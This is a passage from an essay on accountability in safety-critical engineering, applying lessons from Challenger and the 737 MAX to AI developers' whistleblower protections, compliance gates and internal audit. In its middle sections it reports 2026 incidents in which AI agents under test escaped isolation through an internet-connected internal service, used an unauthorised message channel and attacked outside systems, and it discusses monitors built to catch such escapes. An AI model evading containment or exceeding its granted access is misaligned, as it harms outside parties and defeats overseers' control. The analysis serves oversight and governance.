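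The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), blames Lund for failing his professional duty. Managers may weigh safety against schedules and customers, but Lund's role was to give an engineer's judgement, and engineers' codes put public safety first. Davis regards a code as an agreement among engineers. An employer can replace one engineer who refuses dangerous work, just as Thiokol found someone else to sign when McDonald refused. If every engineer would refuse, the employer cannot find a replacement, and no engineer has to choose between conscience and a job. Sharma's licence relies on the same reasoning, but adds a tribunal to enforce the agreement.

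The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had found damaged O-rings on earlier flights, beginning in 1981. Each time, they and their managers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it acceptable and flew again, which made the next flight easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who objected in 1986 had helped to approve those earlier flights. Their case that night was also weak by NASA's standards, because the joints had leaked on a warm day too. NASA's managers were following the organisation's rules when they challenged the engineers' case.

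Davis explains the night before the launch better than Vaughan does. A senior NASA official said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so Lund could have stopped the launch by repeating his advice. But Vaughan better explains the previous five years, when managers did not have to overrule the engineers because the engineers agreed with them. A professional duty helps someone who already sees the danger, but it helps much less when a team has learned to regard the danger as normal. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the evaluation continue on June 27 look more like the engineers who approved the earlier flights.

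Boisjoly later complained that NASA had expected the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when it would normally have asked them to prove it safe. An AI developer could avoid this without any licence by deciding in advance that if an engineer objects to a test, it stays cancelled until someone shows that it is safe.

McDonald and Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened, and Thiokol then sidelined them both. McDonald recovered his position after a member of Congress proposed barring the company from NASA contracts, but few engineers can count on that kind of help.

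### From a duty to speak to a right to speak

British employees must tell their employer about serious and immediate dangers connected with their work. Many American states require licensed engineers to notify their employer and any appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement and puts the public at risk. AI engineers in the United States generally have no such duty, and the debate over them has mostly concerned whether they may speak at all.

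In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. That June he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

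California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees more broadly than others, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework where SB 53 makes that framework binding. Only a "covered employee" is also protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

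A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), if it leads to injury or property damage. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could limit the term to a small safety team. An engineer who trains models and notices that one is cheating might not qualify. Contractors generally do not qualify, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

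The danger must be specific and substantial, and arise from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also have one of the listed causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that novel risks are very hard to measure against such a figure.

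The law, as FindLaw publishes it, protects these reports if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside researchers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except that a director does not receive reports that accuse him or her.

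If an employee sues over retaliation, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the way the developer treated her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This helps her a great deal, because the employer usually holds the records that explain a dismissal. The state's fine for retaliation is a much weaker protection, at no more than $10,000 per violation.

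The Hugging Face attack shows how uncertain the whistleblower protection is. Suppose a member of the team that found the forbidden internet access in late May had written to the attorney general. The law covers autonomous cyberattacks, but she would have needed reasonable cause to foresee a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. Her case would have been stronger if she could show that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, and her job title would not have mattered then. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for leaving out thousands of ordinary staff. The criticism is fair where dangerous conduct is legal, but those staff can still report illegal conduct.

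### Protection elsewhere

EU law protects a wider group. Its 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. From August 2026, it also covers reports of violations of the AI Act. A whistleblower may go straight to the authorities, and in some cases to the public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so an engineer who thought a test was dangerous would have to connect it to a duty in the Act. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone dismissed in San Francisco.

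In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

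Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the federal AI whistleblower bill would cover independent contractors and former staff but offer no financial rewards. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

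### Who has used these channels?

Nobody outside the companies and the attorney general's office can yet say how often staff have used California's protections. The law firm ZwillGen says the attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year from January 1, 2027.

The best-known warnings have reached the public in other ways, such as resignations, press interviews and the 2024 letter. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. They relied on a law written for investors because no AI law protected them.

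A more recent case shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and her co-authors report that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rules on proof would help someone in her position only if their report qualified for protection, and concerns about children using a product might fall well short of a catastrophic risk.

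The first official figures will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that staff are afraid, that few of them qualify, or that managers fix problems before anyone goes to the state. Internal reports will reach a company's directors every quarter, but SB 53 does not require the company to publish their number.

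## How does an organisation make its own staff comply?

Directors who read quarterly summaries of staff reports see them only after the tests they describe are over, so a company that owes a safety duty also has to influence what engineers do on the day of a test. It does this through a compliance programme, which is the set of rules, training, checks, reporting channels and discipline it uses to get staff to meet its duties. The US federal sentencing guidelines provide for lower fines for companies with effective programmes. They also call for a senior person to oversee the programme and for the company to fix any weakness that an offence exposes.

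The rule that no dangerous-capability test runs without verified isolation shows how the parts fit together. These tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computers.

### From a written rule to a blocked test

An engineer can't follow this rule until someone defines its terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a usable definition in its guidance for outside organisations that test models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no connection to anything except the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Some tests need the internet, so the company must also decide who can grant an exception.

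The rule then needs an owner, who keeps it up to date, settles doubtful cases and is accountable if people ignore it. The owner must have the power to stop a test.

Next, the company can build the rule into a gate, a step that engineers can't skip. For example, the program that launches tests might start one only if there is a record of a successful isolation check from the past hour. Engineers then don't have to remember the rule or weigh it against a deadline. A gate that requires a manager's signature works better for unusual cases, but a busy manager may sign without checking.

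A gate only catches problems its designers thought of. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, so a script that looked only for a direct connection would have let the evaluation start. The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape before the real evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

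Neither the people who need the test results nor the team that built the sandbox should certify its isolation, since the builders may overlook the same flaw twice. A security engineer who reports to a different executive could do it instead. Anthropic (2026) lists a similar security plan, first published in October 2024, under which nobody could access a model's weights without other people's authorisation. Separating these roles slows work, and it achieves little if the certifier's promotion depends on the team she is checking.

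An organisation should monitor both its agents and its staff. It can use automated monitors to track what the agents do and a log to record how often engineers override the gate. Fifty overrides in a month would suggest that the gate is badly designed or that engineers no longer take it seriously.

When a monitor or an employee reports a problem, someone who did not run the test should investigate it. Repairs can destroy evidence, so the investigator should copy the records first. OpenAI acknowledges that its security team wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt Artifactory after the outage in early July. A company may have reason not to investigate thoroughly, since strict liability can make it pay for whatever it finds.

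Finally, the company has to decide what happens to people who break the rule. Staff will stop believing in the rule if a star researcher can bypass the gate but a junior engineer gets a warning for doing the same. Pay and promotion probably influence more people than discipline does, because they affect everyone, while few employees ever face a disciplinary hearing.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Operating teams do the risky work and control its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set standards for those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, adapted the arrangement to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could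 reveal risks that nobody was managing and help directors supervise executives.

At an AI developer, the operating teams would include the researchers who design a test, the engineers who build the sandbox, and their managers. The risk and compliance staff would be the security reviewers, the lawyers and the people who maintain the safety framework. They would define isolation, approve exceptions and read the log of overrides. The internal auditors would sample past tests and check whether each was isolated when it ran.

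Banks had all three groups before the financial crisis. The British parliamentary commission that reported on the crisis in 2013 concluded that the arrangement had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had been blurred and that the risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI developer could easily have the same problem, because its most admired employees are usually the ones who build models.

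Internal audit is the least developed part of compliance at AI developers, as far as outsiders can tell. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone checks their decision-making and controls as a whole. They describe audits of the model, the surrounding systems and governance. Applied to the isolation rule, auditors of the model would check whether the test measures what the model can really do. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check whether the sandbox holds and whether alerts reach anybody. Auditors of governance would check whether the right person approved each exception and had the right information.

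Governance audits cost the least money and cause the least delay, but they can make a company look safer than it is. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for security incidents but did not fix a known software flaw, which hackers exploited in 2017. Anthropic had a similar gap between a rule and a working control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who read only the policy would have missed this gap, though trying a forbidden question from a contractor's account would have revealed it in minutes.

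Auditors need logs, incident records and interviews as well as documents, but anyone with access to a model's weights or defences might leak them. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists but can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. An auditor recruited from the team that builds sandboxes should not audit one she recently built. Developers do not need a large audit department at first. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

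Even a quick audit is slow compared with AI development. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered one when a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, the review might have finished just as the agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. Software that checks controls continuously would be faster, but the software itself would need checking. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's quality is limited by the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

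### Who decides at the leading developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, gives much of the internal work to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, oversees how staff carry it out and receives reports of possible violations. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

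It is clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but the officer does jobs that would be separate under the three lines of defence. An officer who had approved a dangerous test could also receive the complaint about it. Anthropic offers some protection against this by letting staff report anonymously, choose to report to an executive who does not report to the officer, and take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board hears about reports every quarter, and at least 200 employees can read the full risk assessments and object to them. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews, but these amount to internal audit only if the reviewers answer to the board.

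Anthropic has published some of its failures to follow its own rules. In 2024 it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. It judged the safety risk minimal, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a breach by deciding that the rule was wrong.

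At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets new laws, it still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

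The 2025 framework mainly concerned the release of models. It required safeguards during development only for models that reached "Critical", the highest level of capability, so the advisory group may have had no reason to consider the July tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that nobody seemed to be governing how developers used their most advanced models internally. It proposed one team to monitor that use and a separate board to oversee it, with staff getting only the access they need.

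Google DeepMind has two internal review bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* names both, and a compliance council elsewhere in the company, as examples of bodies that might approve Google's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. It does not make clear which body would decide in a given case, or who could overrule it.

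### What changed after the incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Much as in the invented case of the forgotten connection, somebody had left internet access open in a test environment, though an outside organisation ran this one. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the environment being set up correctly. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to the company that Anthropic began looking through its records only two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

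Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added an automated monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to commit to its isolation rules and adopted the same rules internally. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required staff to certify each repaired environment before using it again. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. It reported in a separate assessment that its checks on the models before release had not led it to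 expect misbehaviour this serious either.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes technical controls that now stop high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and two independent layers of network isolation around those tests. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

OpenAI's new rule for alerts may matter more. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 would have needed a good reason. Roger Boisjoly wanted the same change in the burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds.

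OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from that attack, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different kind of attack. People can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly rejected some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use for longer.

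### Why staff still break the rules

Employees often neglect a safety task because their employer rewards something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an engineer has ten spare hours a week, which she can spend either completing tests or looking for flaws in the sandbox. She finds both equally tiring. Her employer can count completed tests but can't tell how hard she looks for flaws. If it pays a $300 bonus per test and each test takes two hours, an hour of testing earns her $150 and an hour of looking for flaws earns nothing. She will spend all ten hours on tests, and would still do so if the bonus were cut to $50.

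Paying the engineer for each flaw she reports would encourage her to report trivial ones. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed salary with no bonus can be better, provided that people are willing to do some work without a bonus. The engineer then has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as her manager asks. Alternatively, the organisation can give the two tasks to different people, with a bonus for the one whose output is easy to count and a salary for the other. This is another argument for separating those who run tests from those who certify isolation.

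An AI developer may not pay a bonus per test, but deadlines and promotions can have the same effect, and many employees own shares that gain value when a new model succeeds. A gate helps because the engineer can't complete a test without passing the isolation check, but she may still do the check carelessly.

Discipline alone can't easily overcome incentives to break the rules. Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not authorised, largely to meet sales targets. The bank had rules against this and an ethics hotline, and it dismissed about 5,300 people for it over five years. But it kept the targets until the scandal became public in 2016.

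People sometimes neglect a task because they think it belongs to somebody else. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people at companies that use AI in their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described poor communication between departments. Thirteen thought companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. The sample was small, came from the researchers' own contacts in Ireland and the UK, and included no machine-learning engineers, so the study is only weak evidence about frontier developers. But OpenAI had a similar problem, because the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

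Fear of punishment also keeps information from the people who need it. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors in eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected the better-run units to have fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. She thought nurses in those units felt safe enough to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the study gives managers a reason not to assume that a team with no reported problems is safe.

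### Just culture

Airlines and hospitals have tried to encourage reporting through a "just culture", in which an employer punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later developed a widely used version in which an employer should console someone who makes a simple error, coach someone who takes a risk without recognising it or believing it is justified, and discipline someone who consciously ignores a serious risk.

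An engineer who selects the wrong network from a menu has made an error. If she skips the isolation check because her team always skips it and nothing has ever gone wrong, she and her team need coaching. If she disables the gate when she knows the environment is online, she is reckless. Marx would treat her the same way whether or not the agent escaped, because her conduct was the same either way and the outcome was luck.

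The strongest evidence concerns reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone does not explain the increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Hospitals have found it hard to persuade their staff that it is safe to report mistakes. In a large American survey in 2018, fewer than half of hospital workers' answers about how their employer treated mistakes were favourable.

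Critics object that a just culture excuses too much. Reason proposed a substitution test, which asks whether a similar colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is probably pointless. But when a whole team has stopped checking isolation, every member passes this test. For this reason, Dennis Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Reason's supporters can reply that investigators should then look at the managers who let the habit develop. That reply works only if those managers have to answer for it, and a company may prefer to call the failure systemic and take no further action.

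American aviation deals with this objection by limiting the protection. A pilot who breaks a rule can escape a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, but not if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or came within five years of a previous one. An AI developer could adopt similar limits, and could write precise rules so that deliberate violations are easier to tell from honest mistakes. Someone who ignored OpenAI's 30-minute rule now would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake than the on-call staff of June 27 would have.

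People can still disagree about where a particular case falls. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode the safeguard on a medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake at once. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and pointed to the warnings she had missed, including one on the cap of the vial. Her lawyers argued that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet routinely. In 2022 the jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Nurses' organisations warned that the case would discourage others from reporting their errors.

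An employer's promise not to punish staff binds only the employer, so it can't prevent a prosecution like Vaught's. The protections for Danish controllers and American pilots come from the state. If an AI developer told its engineers that they could safely report an isolation failure, the engineers would still have to consider whether a prosecutor might use the report against them.

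## What happened when aircraft approval moved from named engineers to manufacturers?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but it has too few engineers to check everything. For more than fifty years it has let some manufacturers' employees use part of its authority to do much of the checking. Under the older system, it appointed many of these employees individually. Since 2005 it has increasingly given the authority to companies, which choose their own staff to exercise it.

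The manufacturer has always had to show that its design meets the FAA's standards. The move to manufacturers changed who could confirm this on the FAA's behalf and whom that person answered to.

### The engineer's line to the regulator

Under the older system, the FAA appointed "designated engineering representatives", who examined designs and ran inspections and tests. Some were independent consultants and others worked for the manufacturer. A contact at the FAA supervised each representative's work. The appointment belonged to the individual, like an engineer's licence, and the FAA could refuse to renew it.

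The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under the ODA, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to grant approvals. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing appointed and managed these members with little FAA involvement. One aim of the arrangement was to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA's specialists, so Boeing's managers and advisers filtered the questions first.

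Unit members at Boeing had little freedom to take problems to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that members had to try to solve a problem inside Boeing first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of meeting a requirement, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

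Both systems had a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer paid its engineers' salaries. Under the ODA it also controlled their appointments. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees under the older system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. That threat may have been weaker than he remembered, because the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA very rarely removed designees and took more than three years to remove one of them.

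### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

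In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. In March 2019 a faulty sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight triggered MCAS four times in six minutes, and that aircraft also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

### What investigators attributed to delegation

The FAA delegated more of the project's approval work to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

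The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. They had to review the work the FAA had kept and also supervise the 1,500 members of Boeing's unit. The review team learned that only two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new.

Both investigations found signs of undue pressure on the unit's members. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Among those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are alarming because the members were supposed to be acting for the regulator. But nobody seems to have asked designees under the earlier system the same questions, so we can't tell from the survey whether pressure increased when the system changed.

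The committee's best evidence is that members of the unit knew things the FAA did not. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a failure in about four seconds. Several unit members knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2016 another member asked whether MCAS might activate repeatedly. Boeing's staff made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the FAA never heard about his concern.

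No rule required these engineers to tell the FAA about the problem. Their job was to decide whether a design met the requirements, and a design can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. An engineer under the older system would have had the same narrow task, but she would have spoken regularly to somebody at the FAA and might have mentioned the problem.

### What delegation does not explain

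The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe, provided that the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly. Most aviation authorities delegate. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the ODA was fully in operation, which makes it hard to argue that approval by companies is always dangerous.

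Many of the mistakes were in the design. Boeing's own instructions required it to try to eliminate a danger by design before relying on pilots, but it relied on pilots to correct false activations of the MCAS software without first doing so. Boeing intended MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The review team found no analysis of the software's risks after that change. Boeing's engineers considered the high-speed version more critical, and thought repeated activations would be no worse than one because pilots would correct each one.

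The rules also let Boeing treat the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Boeing had many competent specialists, but the process only required the company to assess the parts it changed and the areas they affected. Nobody had to examine how all the changes worked together, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

At the FAA too, test pilots in Seattle knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but the office that decided what training pilots needed did not. That office agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while Boeing was making the system more powerful. The House Transportation Committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables.

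Investigators differed in how much they blamed the FAA's attitude. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, accused the agency of "regulatory capture", meaning it had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, put more weight on procedures. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft. The FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

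Returning the work to government engineers might not have solved this. Senate Commerce Committee staff, drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### The 2020 reform

In 2018, just before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions that a company's authorisation covered. Congress kept the ODA but changed it in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which removed the words "delegate fully", according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

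Companies still select the members of their units, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each person an aircraft designer selects. Under the U.S. Code, a company with suitable safety systems may let a candidate work for up to 30 days while the FAA decides. The Act also required the FAA to assign its own staff to advise unit members at manufacturers of large aircraft, which restores some of the direct contact that earlier designees had with the FAA.

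The Act then placed a personal duty on the people most able to apply pressure. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* makes it unlawful for a supervisor at one of these manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and violators can face a civil penalty. Interference means either giving the member other duties that conflict with that work or "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats. A manager who quietly gives an awkward engineer a poor pay rise would be difficult to penalise under this definition.

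In February 2024, an expert panel that the same Act had required the FAA to set up reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA has also supervised Boeing more closely. It renewed the company's authorisation for three years in 2022, although Boeing had asked for five, and for another three in 2025. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let the company issue them again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

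That month the regulator also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards. The events took place between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the reform. They show that members still faced pressure, but that this member refused to give way and the regulator found out.

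It is too early to say whether the reform has made aircraft safer. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify serious new risks at Boeing's unit, and the FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. This incident is weak evidence about the new appointment rules because the failure was in manufacturing, not design approval.

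### One acquittal and three agreements

Prosecutors charged one individual over the MAX. Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 and dealt with the FAA over manuals and training. He had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016, after using a simulator, he realised that MCAS now operated at low speeds and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors accused him of then hiding the change from the FAA to spare airlines the cost of extra training.

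Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two of the six charges. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours.

Boeing had already accepted responsibility for much the same conduct. In January 2021 prosecutors charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it improved its compliance programme. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The agreement stated that senior management had not been involved.

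Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the government planned to choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the two sides made a third agreement, under which Boeing avoided prosecution by promising more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the decision to abandon the prosecution but had no power to prevent it.

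Boeing therefore paid heavily, without being convicted, for a deception that a jury was not convinced its employee had committed. The two outcomes are legally consistent because a company's admission does not bind its staff. But a fraud charge was a poor fit for this disaster because it focused on what one pilot told the FAA, while most of the failures that investigators described were in the design, the safety analysis and the supervision. No senior executive faced criminal charges. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

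### Lessons for AI developers

Frontier developers already choose the employees who test their models and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. These employees resemble the members of Boeing's unit, except that no regulator has appointed or can remove them. If a legislature let developers approve their own models on its behalf, the MAX case is a reason to give the approving staff a direct line to the regulator, stop their managers from setting their pay, and tell them to report dangers that break no rule. Without that last instruction, an OpenAI engineer who saw agents using an unauthorised message channel in May 2026 might have reasoned, as Boeing's engineers did, that nobody had violated a requirement.

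This case isn't enough to decide whether AI approvals should rest with individuals or companies. It concerns one aircraft from one manufacturer, and the House committee did not examine how other companies used the same authority. Boeing was also competing hard with Airbus, and the FAA was short of engineers, so nobody can isolate the effect of changing who held the authority.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' staff even more than the FAA did. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed standards, yet the House Transportation Committee reported that in 2015 a Boeing employee described FAA officials at a presentation on the MAX as "like dogs watching T.V." A new agency would find it even harder to compete with AI developers for people who understand the models. It might use outside auditors, but it would still need enough of its own experts to recognise when a developer's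 engineers had missed something.

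## Should inspectors check procedures or outcomes?

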